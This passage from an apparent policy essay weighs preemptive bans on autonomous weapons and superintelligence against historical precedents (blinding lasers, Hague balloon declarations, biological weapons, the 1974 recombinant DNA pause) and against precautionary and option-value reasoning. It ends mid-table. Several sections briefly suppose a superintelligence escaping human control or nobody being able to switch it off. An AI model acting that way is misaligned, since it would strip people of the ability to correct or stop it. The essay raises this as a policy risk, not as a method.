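Opponents of a ban can use the "never" claim themselves. If an autonomous weapon can never obey the law of war, using it is already illegal, and a new treaty seems redundant. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the purpose is to keep a weapon off the battlefield if every use would be unlawful, and to restrict it if only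 some uses would be.

Human Rights Watch replied in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to have a procedure for these reviews, though by Buchan's count the protocol binds more than 170. Buchan gives a lower figure, "fewer than 20", from a 2019 article. Neither figure is current, and the difference between them does not show that states have stopped holding reviews. The true number may be higher than both, because states don't have to publish their reviews.

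It also matters which states review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both conduct reviews, though the United States does so by policy rather than legal duty. Many of the states without a review procedure may never design an autonomous weapon, but they might buy one, and Article 36 also covers purchases.

Human Rights Watch's other criticisms are therefore stronger than the number. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. In 2016 Human Rights Watch knew of no state that had stopped developing a weapon because it failed a review. AI makes reviews harder, since developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. The draft rules discussed in the 2026 weapons talks would not have fixed these problems. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants objected that the text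 only recommended legal reviews, even though parties to the protocol already have to conduct them.

ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* says autonomous weapons are "already a reality", so the existing system has not kept them out of service. The reviews may have failed, or the weapons may have passed because they are lawful in the situations for which armies approved them, such as shooting down missiles. If they passed for that reason, the claim that no autonomous weapon can comply is too broad.

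A treaty could add something even if the claim were true. Human Rights Watch points out that a treaty could prohibit development and production, whereas the law of war mainly governs use, and that it would spare states from arguing about each weapon separately. It could also address moral objections that fall outside a legal review. Human Rights Watch adds that the reviews neglect human rights law, but this seems to be a fault in how states conduct them, because Article 36 refers to "any other rule of international law" that binds the state.

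The charge that a ban would be redundant is more awkward for Asaro than for other defenders of dignity, because he holds that the law already implies a duty to have a human decide. By his account, a treaty would mostly spell out an existing rule. He thinks this is worth doing because a clear rule would steer research towards tools that help humans decide and stop armies from handing decisions over to machines little by little.

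### Does a ban on a useless weapon cost anything?

One possible argument for a ban, that it would sacrifice nothing because AI can never do the job, depends entirely on the "never" claim. If that claim is wrong, the ban could lead to deaths that a better weapon would have prevented.

Even if AI weapons will never be able to tell soldiers from civilians, it doesn't follow that armies would give up nothing under a ban. Such a weapon can still win battles, and an army that cares little about civilians might find it very useful, which is a good reason to ban it.

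Human Rights Watch makes a more careful version of the argument, that "many potential benefits" are available from other systems. Remotely controlled weapons can be precise and keep soldiers at a distance, and simpler automatic systems can stop missiles. But neither replaces a weapon that operates out of contact with humans. Sparrow notes that submarines have to avoid communicating to stay hidden, and that communications satellites would be among the first targets in a war between major powers. Human Rights Watch considers it dangerous for a weapon to operate without any possibility of human override. It may be right, but then it is arguing that the loss is worth accepting rather than that there is no loss.

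A critic can also ask why anyone would need to ban a weapon that doesn't work, since armies would have no reason to use it. But people often deploy AI that doesn't work, as the 283 failures collected by Raji and colleagues illustrate. Human Rights Watch expects the same from armies, because a state that fears falling behind has a reason to field "substandard" weapons with untested features. Designers might then learn which situations a weapon cannot handle only after it encounters them in war. Asaro remarks that if autonomous weapons were impossible, there would be "no need to ban them". But armies can already build a weapon that chooses its targets badly, even though one that chooses them lawfully may be impossible.

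This answer requires only that the weapons fail now. It supports keeping them out of service until someone shows that they work, but gives no reason to continue the ban after that. An advocate who adds that they will never work is predicting that no one will ever show this.

### When an advocate has both kinds of reason

Human Rights Watch opposes autonomous weapons because it expects them to break the law, but also because of accountability, dignity and the risk of an arms race. If fair tests showed that a machine was better than soldiers at distinction and proportionality, the first reason would be gone and the accountability argument would apply to fewer attacks. That would weaken the case for a ban but not settle the matter, because the arguments about dignity and an arms race would remain.

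Advocates rarely say how much each reason contributes to their case, so it is hard to tell how much weaker the case would be without one of them. Human Rights Watch defends a complete ban as the only option that would address all the problems with these weapons. If one of those problems went away, Human Rights Watch would have to show again that a complete ban is necessary, because a narrower rule might deal with the rest.

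The ban might also have to cover different weapons. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a machine shoots down a missile or sinks an unmanned submarine, so the dignity argument gives no reason to prohibit those uses. It supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign group Article 36 considers such a ban critical for protecting civilians, but its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that the draft rules states discussed in 2026 did not include one. The draft was instead meant to preserve "appropriate human judgement and control". A government could support that rule even if it believed machines would one day judge better than people.

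The dignity argument covers some cases that the argument about distinction does not. If an autonomous weapon attacked enemy soldiers in a desert with no civilians for a hundred miles, it could comply fully with the rule of distinction, but Rosert and Sauer would still want it banned.

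## Learning from earlier preemptive bans

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons point out that states have preemptively banned a weapon before. In October 1995, states prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the convention through which they now discuss autonomous weapons. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) describes such bans as the exception rather than the rule. Of the four early prohibitions discussed here, only one was justified mainly by what the technology could not do, and it expired after five years.

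### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, took part in the negotiations and described them in detail in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Sweden and Switzerland first raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, with a draft resolution that called the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states that wanted such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

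The Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied whether armies were likely to get the weapons, what the beams did to the eye, and how blindness compared with other war injuries. The comparison mattered because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The experts disagreed about whether the existing rule against unnecessary suffering already covered blinding lasers, but most of them wanted a specific treaty.

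Two laser weapons ended the indifference in 1995. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, claiming in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant". The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was officially for use against optical equipment but could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away.

In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose a new protocol on blinding lasers at the preparatory talks. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on the American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. On 1 September, three weeks before the treaty conference opened, the Pentagon announced it would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The negotiators based the protocol on that phrase.

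### What the protocol covers

The protocol forbids states to use laser weapons, or transfer them to anyone, if permanent blinding is their only combat function or one of several. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol doesn't mention development, so a state can design a blinding laser without violating it.

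Armies also kept the lasers they already relied on for measuring distances and guiding weapons. They must take feasible precautions against blinding people with these lasers, but the protocol does not prohibit incidental blinding, even by lasers aimed at optical equipment. The exemption for optical equipment could become a loophole, since a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and therefore not exempt.

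The negotiators spent much of their time on the word "specifically". The American delegation said it covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its several functions, the French thought it meant "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The Red Cross persuaded the delegations to write the American reading into the text. Without that change, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose.

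### A ban on a weapon that would work

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to treaty delegates, collects the reasons states and others gave for banning blinding lasers. Many found deliberate blinding abhorrent. The Red Cross warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts expected terrorists and criminals to get it. Rich countries would have had the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, so their armies had some reason to prefer that nobody have it. Several governments also wanted a clear rule rather than an argument about whether the general law already applied.

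The case against blinding lasers assumed that they would work, and none of these reasons is a claim about what lasers could never do. A more reliable laser would only have blinded more people. The objection to the injury was, in the previous section's terms, an in-principle argument.

The ban on blinding laser weapons depended on one technical fact, that doctors could not repair the damage. The protocol defines permanent blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable" loss of sight. If surgeons learned to restore a burned retina, a laser that caused only that injury might fall outside the ban. The negotiators wrote this condition into the definition, so they did not have to predict that surgeons would never learn to do it.

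As far as anyone can tell, the protocol has held. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, while the conference was still meeting, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. The protocol came into force in July 1998 and has 109 parties (United Nations, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1995). The law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no signatory had violated it and no state had used blinding lasers in armed conflict. Scharre and Lamberth found in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that no army had yet fielded them, although many could have built them.

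This is good evidence about use, because an army would struggle to hide large numbers of blinded soldiers, but much weaker evidence about laboratory work, which nobody inspects.

### Balloons that could not aim

Of the earlier preemptive bans, the 1899 declaration on balloons comes closest to one justified by what a technology will never do. At a peace conference in The Hague, states agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) quotes the report of an American delegate, Captain Crozier, who argued that balloons "as they now exist" could not be used with any accuracy, so the people hit might have nothing to do with the fighting.

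Human Rights Watch makes a similar claim about autonomous weapons and civilians. But Crozier was describing the balloons of 1899, and he expected them to improve, so he proposed a ban of only five years. The ban was in force from September 1900 to September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*).

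When the states met again in 1907, they had steerable airships, and aeroplanes were developing quickly. Only 27 of the 44 states agreed to renew the ban, and France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan were not among them. The renewed ban applied only in wars between its parties and stopped applying as soon as a non-party joined the war.

In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. German air raids on Britain later killed about 1,400 people. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany did this "despite" the Hague prohibitions. That is misleading with regard to the balloon declarations, because the first had expired and Germany never signed the second. A separate rule prohibited bombing undefended towns, but it did little to stop the bombing.

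The 1907 declaration was supposed to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never took place, so the United States and China have never formally left it. Ukraine, which is not a party, has recently sent balloons carrying explosives and satellite-triggered releases into Russia, so the technology may be becoming useful again.

### Biological weapons

A 1925 protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention went further and prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention was less purely preemptive than the laser ban, since several governments had already run biological weapons programmes. But these weapons had not become a regular part of war. They were unattractive to militaries because they work slowly and may infect the side that releases them, and because the great powers also had nuclear weapons.

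The convention permits or bans work on dangerous microbes according to its purpose, so a laboratory may keep a microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This permits medical work but makes cheating hard to detect, since vaccine and weapons work can use the same microbes and equipment. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

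The Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Scharre and Lamberth describe a massive, secret programme that continued into the 1990s, yet they still rank the convention among the most successful weapons bans ever. That ranking is defensible if success means that armies don't use biological weapons, but for about twenty years the convention failed to stop their development in one of the two countries that mattered most.

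### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists rather than states imposed the fourth prohibition, which covered research rather than weapons. By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. The committee feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

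Berg's committee asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or had ways to prevent the spread. It did not say that the experiments could never be safe. About seven months later, in February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required more containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The requirements ranged from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the early fears had been too great.

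| Ban | Basis | Activity covered | Duration | Value at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles from balloons, 1899 | Balloons could not be aimed | Use in wars between parties | Five years | Low in 1899, rising fast by 1907 | Expired, and the main air powers refused to renew it |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Suffering, danger to civilians, fear of an arms race | Development, production and stockpiling | Unlimited | Limited for states with nuclear weapons | Germs did not become a regular weapon, but the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
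| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Unknown risk of spreading disease | Named experiments | About seven months | High for science, little commerce yet | Scientists largely complied, then adopted graded rules |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Cruelty of the injury, fear of proliferation | Use and transfer | Unlimited | Some, but armies had substitutes | No army had fielded them by 2022 |

### What the bans that held had in common

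Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states will give it up. The balloon declaration fits this well, since support for it collapsed once aircraft became useful. Blinding lasers fit less clearly, since they were banned even though the political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva, says they had "considerable military utility". Crootof argues that they were useful but not uniquely so, because armies could still dazzle an enemy temporarily and could legally use a laser to kill. A ban deprives a state only of the weapon's advantage over the next best alternative, and for blinding lasers that advantage was small.

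Clear definitions also helped. At the same 1899 conference, states banned projectiles whose purpose was to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters into the wind at Ypres, then argued that the ban covered only projectiles. From cases like this, Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a preemptive ban does better if it describes what a weapon is intended to do, because nobody can foresee the technical details. The laser protocol did this. But a broad definition cannot preserve a ban that powerful states no longer want, as happened with the ban that covered "other new methods of a similar nature".

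Some of these bans were easier to accept because they could be revised. Biologists could agree to a pause because they expected to reconsider it soon, and the laser negotiators could leave production to a later conference. But the option to revise a ban doesn't make it last. The balloon declaration had the firmest review date of these bans, and after the review it no longer bound the countries with the most aircraft.

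Fear of retaliation may matter more than any of this once a war begins. The main powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas but hardly used it against each other on the battlefield. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint mainly to the expectation that using gas would bring retaliation in kind and little military gain. On their account, the 1925 treaty was useful mainly because both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit.

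### Four cases are too few

It is hard to say how many of these four bans succeeded. Two held if the Soviet programme counts as a failure of the biological weapons ban, and three did if that ban is judged only by whether armies use biological weapons in war. The balloon declaration could also count as a success, because it ran for its agreed five years.

Experts disagree about larger cases for the same reason. Newton (2015), in *Back to the Future*, doubts the value of total bans. He cites what he calls a minimal decline in landmine use after the 1997 treaty banning them, and the spread of improvised bombs that do the same job. Scharre and Lamberth call the treaty generally successful and report that states have removed or destroyed over 53 million mines. Newton judges a ban by whether it changes everyone's behaviour, a standard that hardly any law meets.

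There are also more possible explanations than cases. Crootof lists twelve features that make a weapons ban more likely to work, drawing on her own research and that of law professor Sean Watts. Twelve features, each present or absent, can combine in 4,096 ways, and four bans can illustrate at most four of them. Adding more treaties would help, but many treaties influenced one another. The ban on cluster munitions, for example, followed the ban on landmines and involved many of the same campaigners.

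The pattern looks neater in hindsight than it was. A weapon that nobody has used in war may seem unimportant partly because the ban kept armies from finding out what it could do. The delegates in 1899 did not know that aircraft would transform war, and the generals in 1915 overestimated gas. A government deciding about AI also has to estimate military value in advance, which those delegates and generals got wrong.

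No one can observe what would have happened without a ban. The timing of the Pentagon's cancellation suggests that the laser talks made a difference. It is less clear that the ban on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect had an effect, because such fragments have no obvious military advantage and armies might have ignored these weapons anyway.

### Two readings for AI

Human Rights Watch treats the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. It finds that both debates raise the same worries about public conscience, harm to civilians, proliferation and unclear law. It also answers the objection that a ban would hold back useful technology, pointing out that military laser guidance kept improving after 1995 and that surgeons now routinely use lasers to correct eyesight.

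In the memorandum, Human Rights Watch admits that autonomous weapons are a broad class, unlike blinding lasers, and that they might transform war, which lasers would not have done. It concludes that these differences make a ban "even more pressing".

Crootof replies that this ignores how they affect states' willingness to agree. The more a weapon could change war, the more reason there may be to ban it, and the less likely armies are to give it up. She finds that only one of her twelve features, the engagement of campaign groups, favours a successful ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use such weapons, which can react faster than any person and go where no person could survive. Cheating would also be hard to detect, since, as Communications of the ACM points out, only a few lines of code may separate a lethal robot from a harmless one.

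Crootof counts it against a ban that autonomous weapons "can be used in a discriminate manner", meaning that they can spare civilians. This dispute is about whether they can. If Human Rights Watch is right that they can't, a second feature favours a ban. That would strengthen the moral case, but the weapons would still be fast and cheats hard to catch, so a ban might not hold.

Scharre and Lamberth take a position between the two. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and think banning all military AI is about as realistic as banning industrialisation would have been in 1899. But states did write rules for particular industrial weapons, and some worked. A treaty against weapons designed to hunt people would be closer to the laser protocol than a treaty against autonomy in general would be, because it would prohibit a specific purpose and still allow missile defence.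 It would still need the consent of the major military powers. The United States dropped its opposition to the laser protocol shortly before the 1995 conference, whereas in November 2026 the states meeting under the same convention agreed only to elaborate a possible accord by 2028.

The European Union's rule on emotion recognition is already much like the laser protocol, since it restricts particular uses and not research. Employers also have an easy substitute for the technology, which is to ask people how they feel.

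Superintelligence fits the pattern worst because its expected value is enormous and there is no agreed test for when a system counts as superintelligent. The 1974 pause is the nearest precedent because, like the proposed ban on superintelligence, it was meant to last until people understood the danger or could contain it. But Berg's committee asked biologists to postpone a short list of experiments, and no industry depended on them then.

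## Deciding between precaution and waiting

Governments seldom have proof that AI will always fail at a task, or that it will one day succeed. They still have to decide, because doing nothing leaves the technology legal. Under the precautionary principle in environmental law, a government may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Economists use the theory of option value to work out when it is better to put off a decision until people know more. Both ideas deal with mistakes that nobody can undo, and campaigners for a ban can appeal to either.

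### From Rio to autonomous weapons

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The idea owes much to cases such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded such dangers because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

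The Rio wording removes one excuse for inaction by allowing a government to act without proof of harm, but it doesn't require a ban. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version, in which governments *should* take precautionary measures and whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof". A manufacturer would then have to make the case that its product is safe.

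Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons meet the three conditions of the Rio version. The harm would be serious and irreversible, because the weapons would transform war and be difficult to eliminate once armies had them. There is scientific uncertainty, because nobody has proved that engineers can't make the weapons lawful, and there is "an equal lack of proof" that they can. A treaty would be cost-effective, because negotiating and implementing it would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.

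The argument about uncertainty is hard to combine with the claim that machines will never obey the law of war, because anyone who knew that would not be uncertain. An advocate can offer precaution as a fallback in case the "never" claim is wrong, but they must then justify the ban without that claim. A lack of proof on both sides also doesn't make both outcomes equally likely. Nobody has proved whether it will rain tomorrow, but the chance of rain may still be 90%.

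The argument about cost has a bigger gap, because it includes the expense of making a treaty but not any civilians whom better weapons might have saved. Anderson and Waxman had raised this point three years earlier. If a treaty prohibits even research, they wrote, future generations "will not even be aware" of the benefits they have lost, and supporters of the ban must accept responsibility for that risk. Human Rights Watch did argue, elsewhere in the publication that makes the cost argument, that other weapons could supply many of the benefits. The calculation should include that argument, which is a reason to think the loss is small.

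### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) based a general objection on this kind of gap. He agrees that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty, and he compares sensible precaution to buying insurance, but he objects to the strong form of the principle. In a shorter article published by the Cato Institute, he explains that the strong form applies even to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and that it reverses the burden of proof.

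The strong principle forbids any step that creates a risk to health or the environment until it is shown to be safe. He argues that every step creates some such risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction, "and everything in between". For example, autonomous weapons may kill civilians whom soldiers would have spared, but if a government bans them, soldiers may kill civilians whom a better machine would have spared. Someone who applied strong precaution consistently would have to reject both allowing the weapons and banning them.

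Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. He blames several habits of thought:

- People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new technology may do and neglect the good it may do.
- They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.
- They think about how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.
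- They assume that nature is benign and that danger comes from human interference.
- They look at one problem at a time and miss the side effects of solving it.

Most of these habits could affect the weapons debate. A robot firing on a school bus is much easier to picture than a family that survived because a machine didn't panic. Many people also treat the human soldier as the safe starting point, as some people treat nature. Supporters of the weapons have the same habits, though. A general who vividly imagines an enemy's robot army may not ask how likely it is. Knowing why people fear these weapons doesn't tell us whether the weapons are dangerous.

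Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the principle Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall found that Sunstein's argument tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. But most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases, including asbestos, failing to regulate did much more harm than regulating.

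Sunstein considers the weak versions harmless but trivial, since everybody already agrees that absolute proof isn't necessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, because he thinks a weak version still limits how governments may reason. It rules out any decision method that treats a lack of certainty as enough to reject a precaution. A diplomat who refused to discuss a weapons treaty until somebody proved that the weapons break the law would be using such a method. But ruling out a bad reason for delay doesn't show that a ban is right. To show that, a government has to compare the risks on both sides, and here Sunstein's objection still holds.

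### Gardiner's narrower principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) avoids the paralysis by limiting the principle to a few cases. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Under maximin, you choose the first because 6 is better than 5, even though this may mean giving up 8 points to protect one.

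Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. Maximin is reasonable when people don't know the probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, when they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and when the risk includes outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner later added a fourth condition, that the outcomes be realistic.

He argues that climate change plausibly qualifies because some possible outcomes are catastrophic and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. He also cites estimates that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, such a cost would mean that the United States took until 2062 to reach the average income it would otherwise have reached in 2060.

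Emotion recognition at work doesn't meet these conditions, because a wrong guess about an employee's mood can be unjust but isn't a catastrophe. A ban on it needs ordinary arguments about its benefits and drawbacks, and those may be enough, since employers would lose little.

It is harder to say whether autonomous weapons meet the conditions for precaution. Human Rights Watch describes a possible disaster in which one weapon in a swarm malfunctions, the swarm launches a massive attack, and the enemy responds in kind. Many people would call that unacceptable. But the danger comes mainly from large, connected systems, and is much smaller for a gun that shoots down missiles over a ship. The condition about gains is also in dispute, because Anderson and Waxman hope that these weapons will save civilian lives, which nobody can call a minor gain.

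Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes if losing control of it is a realistic possibility. It seems to fail the condition about gains, because its supporters expect enormous benefits. But the prohibition called for in 2025 would end once scientists agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and the public supported it. The world would therefore lose only some years of benefits if control is possible, as in Schelling's example, and no safe benefits if it isn't. That makes the loss much smaller than it first appears, although scientists might fail to agree about a system that was in fact safe, and people who are ill today may not live through the delay.

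Much of the argument about superintelligence concerns the fourth condition. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that imagined catastrophes must be at least minimally plausible to justify precautions, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Without this requirement, anyone could justify banning anything by inventing a horrible enough story. But deciding which stories are realistic is partly a judgment about probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Gardiner's reply to many critics also applies here. He says they often object to the principle when they mean that a particular case doesn't meet its conditions.

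Other philosophers doubt that one rule can cover every case. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's version and recommends a collection of precautionary practices modelled on those of navigation. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) observes that writers increasingly propose a precautionary principle specifically for catastrophes, although many still deny that a single principle covers all risks.

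### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of keeping a choice open in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a country can preserve or turn into farmland. The country knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because nobody has studied all the species in it. Once farmers have cleared the forest, nobody can bring it back.

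Suppose the country leaves the forest standing for now and studies it. Clearing the forest later is worth 140 in total, whatever the study finds. Preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be less valuable. A country that waits can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average. A promise today to preserve the forest forever would be worth 190 on average, because the country would keep the forest even when farmland was better.

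Waiting also has an advantage over clearing the forest at once, because the country can't undo the clearing if the forest turns out to be valuable. Even someone who cared only about the average result, and not about avoiding risk, would want to keep the choice open.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime and are still free to act on it. If the country never studied the forest, or if loggers cleared it during the study, the country would gain nothing by waiting.

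Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will usually involve some restriction of an irreversible activity. In their example, waiting means not clearing the forest, because the option worth protecting is the one that people would lose by acting. The theory therefore doesn't clearly support delaying a ban on AI weapons until researchers have found out how well they work, even though a ban might throw away a valuable technology and states can always adopt a ban later.

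So it matters which step is harder to reverse. Countries can repeal a ban more easily than they can collect a weapon that dozens of armies and armed groups have bought, although treaties are slow to change and a research team that has broken up may take years to rebuild. If Human Rights Watch is right that autonomous weapons would be difficult to eliminate, option value is a reason to keep them out of service while people learn more. The argument would be even stronger for a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

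A ban can also fail Fisher's test, however, if it stops all the research that would show whether machines can obey the law. The choice then stays open, but nobody learns anything that would help make it. Engineers could learn by using the weapons instead, but they might discover a flaw only after it had killed people.

The OECD describes a similar difficulty with climate change. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that continues while governments wait may also be impossible to reverse. Because both losses may be permanent, the theory doesn't automatically favour acting or waiting. Option value also isn't always large. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In the weapons debate too, disagreement about the technology's value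 may matter more than any gain from better timing.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence comes while there is still time to use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued around 1980 that it often doesn't. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy but the effects are unknown. By the time the effects are clear, the "constituencies that have accreted around the technology," as *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls them, have an interest in keeping it.

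This directly challenges the argument from option value. The forest was still there when the study's results came in. But by the time a government has seen what a technology does, companies, armies and voters may depend on it so much that the government can no longer do what it now knows it should have done.

The dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. When states banned blinding lasers in 1995, experts already understood the injury and no army yet depended on the weapons, so states briefly had both good evidence and the power to act. The aircraft of 1907 fit Collingridge's pattern better, because by the time everyone could see what they might do in a war, the main air powers no longer wanted to give them up.

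Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling connect his work with current concerns about accountability and public involvement in technology policy in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His advice doesn't settle whether to ban something, because both a ban and permission can become hard to correct. But it suggests asking, before adopting either, how anyone would find out that it was a mistake and who would have the power to change it.

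### Anderson and Waxman against wait-and-see

Opponents of a ban don't have to favour waiting. Anderson and Waxman call the wait-and-see view "shortsighted and faulty". Some autonomous weapons were already possible when they wrote in 2013. For reasons close to Collingridge's, they wanted lawyers involved before engineers settled on designs that would be hard to change and before governments had fixed ideas about what was acceptable.

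A government that waits may never notice the moment to act, because a weapon can become autonomous through small changes that each reduce the human role, with no obvious point at which it crosses the line. A small armed robot might at first only look for enemy weapons and alert a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. The next version might fire unless the soldier stops it. A later version might need permission only when it predicts civilian harm above some level.

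Anderson and Waxman argue that the same gradual change counts against a ban, because states would struggle to agree on which of these robots it covered. They add that the states most likely to build the weapons are the least likely to accept limits, and that a binding treaty written early might soon be obsolete. They propose instead that the United States develop strict internal standards, review each weapon as it evolves, and explain its principles openly enough for other countries to adopt them. Over time, shared expectations would make unlawful weapons politically damaging to build or sell.

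Human Rights Watch answered that this was unrealistic. It doubted that governments would stop being secretive about military technology, and it predicted that armies would probably have the weapons before shared norms formed. The Pentagon's unreleased review of the Minab school strike supports the point about secrecy. But the campaign for a treaty has not produced binding rules either. Thirteen years after Anderson and Waxman wrote, governments have mostly waited, which both sides warned against.

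### Asking for proof before permission

In 2025 and 2026 several critics of AI moved the argument from what AI can never do to what its developers should have to show first. Like the Wingspread version of precaution, the October 2025 statement on superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to wait until scientists broadly agreed that a superintelligence would not escape control. In 2026 Shoker and Dorsey made the more limited demand that armies test targeting systems under realistic conditions before using them.

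Sunstein would ask what would be lost by delaying, and the answer differs between the two proposals. An army that tests a targeting tool for another year can keep using its existing methods, and will know more at the end. With superintelligence, some of the evidence may have to come from systems that are only slightly less capable and are themselves risky to build. A rule that requires proof needs to leave some safe way of getting it, or it is in effect a permanent ban. Supporters of a permanent ban may be content with that, but they should say so.

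Rapid progress makes it more dangerous to wait before banning either autonomous weapons or superintelligence. If AI improves in other areas as quickly as it did on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, governments may have very little time in which they understand a system and can still restrict it. Broad progress also brings the danger from superintelligence closer, but one of the reasons for banning autonomous weapons becomes weaker if machines get better at telling soldiers from civilians.

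### A simple model

A small calculation can show how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that AI reaches the standard required for the task. If it does, permitting the technology brings a benefit *B*. If it doesn't, there is a chance *d* that people use the failing system anyway, which does harm *H*. Permission is then worth, on average,

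*pB* − (1 − *p*)*dH*

A ban is worth 0, because it prevents both the benefit and the harm. The ban is the better choice when the expression is negative, which is when

*p* < *dH* / (*B* + *dH*)

Suppose that *B* is 10, *H* is 40 and *d* is 0.5. The expected harm from a failing system, *dH*, is 20, so the threshold is 20/30, or about 0.67. If the chance that AI will succeed is 60%, the expected value of permission is 6 − 8 = −2. The ban is therefore the better choice, even though the claim that AI will never succeed is probably wrong.

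Now suppose that *B* is 10, *H* is only 10 and *d* is 0.1. The expected harm falls to 1 and the threshold to 1/11, or about 0.09, so a ban is justified only if the chance of failure is more than about 91%. If AI has a 20% chance of success, permission has an expected value of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so a ban is a mistake even though the person who says "never" is probably right.

| | *B* | *H* | *d* | A ban wins if *p* is below |
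|---|---|---|---|---|
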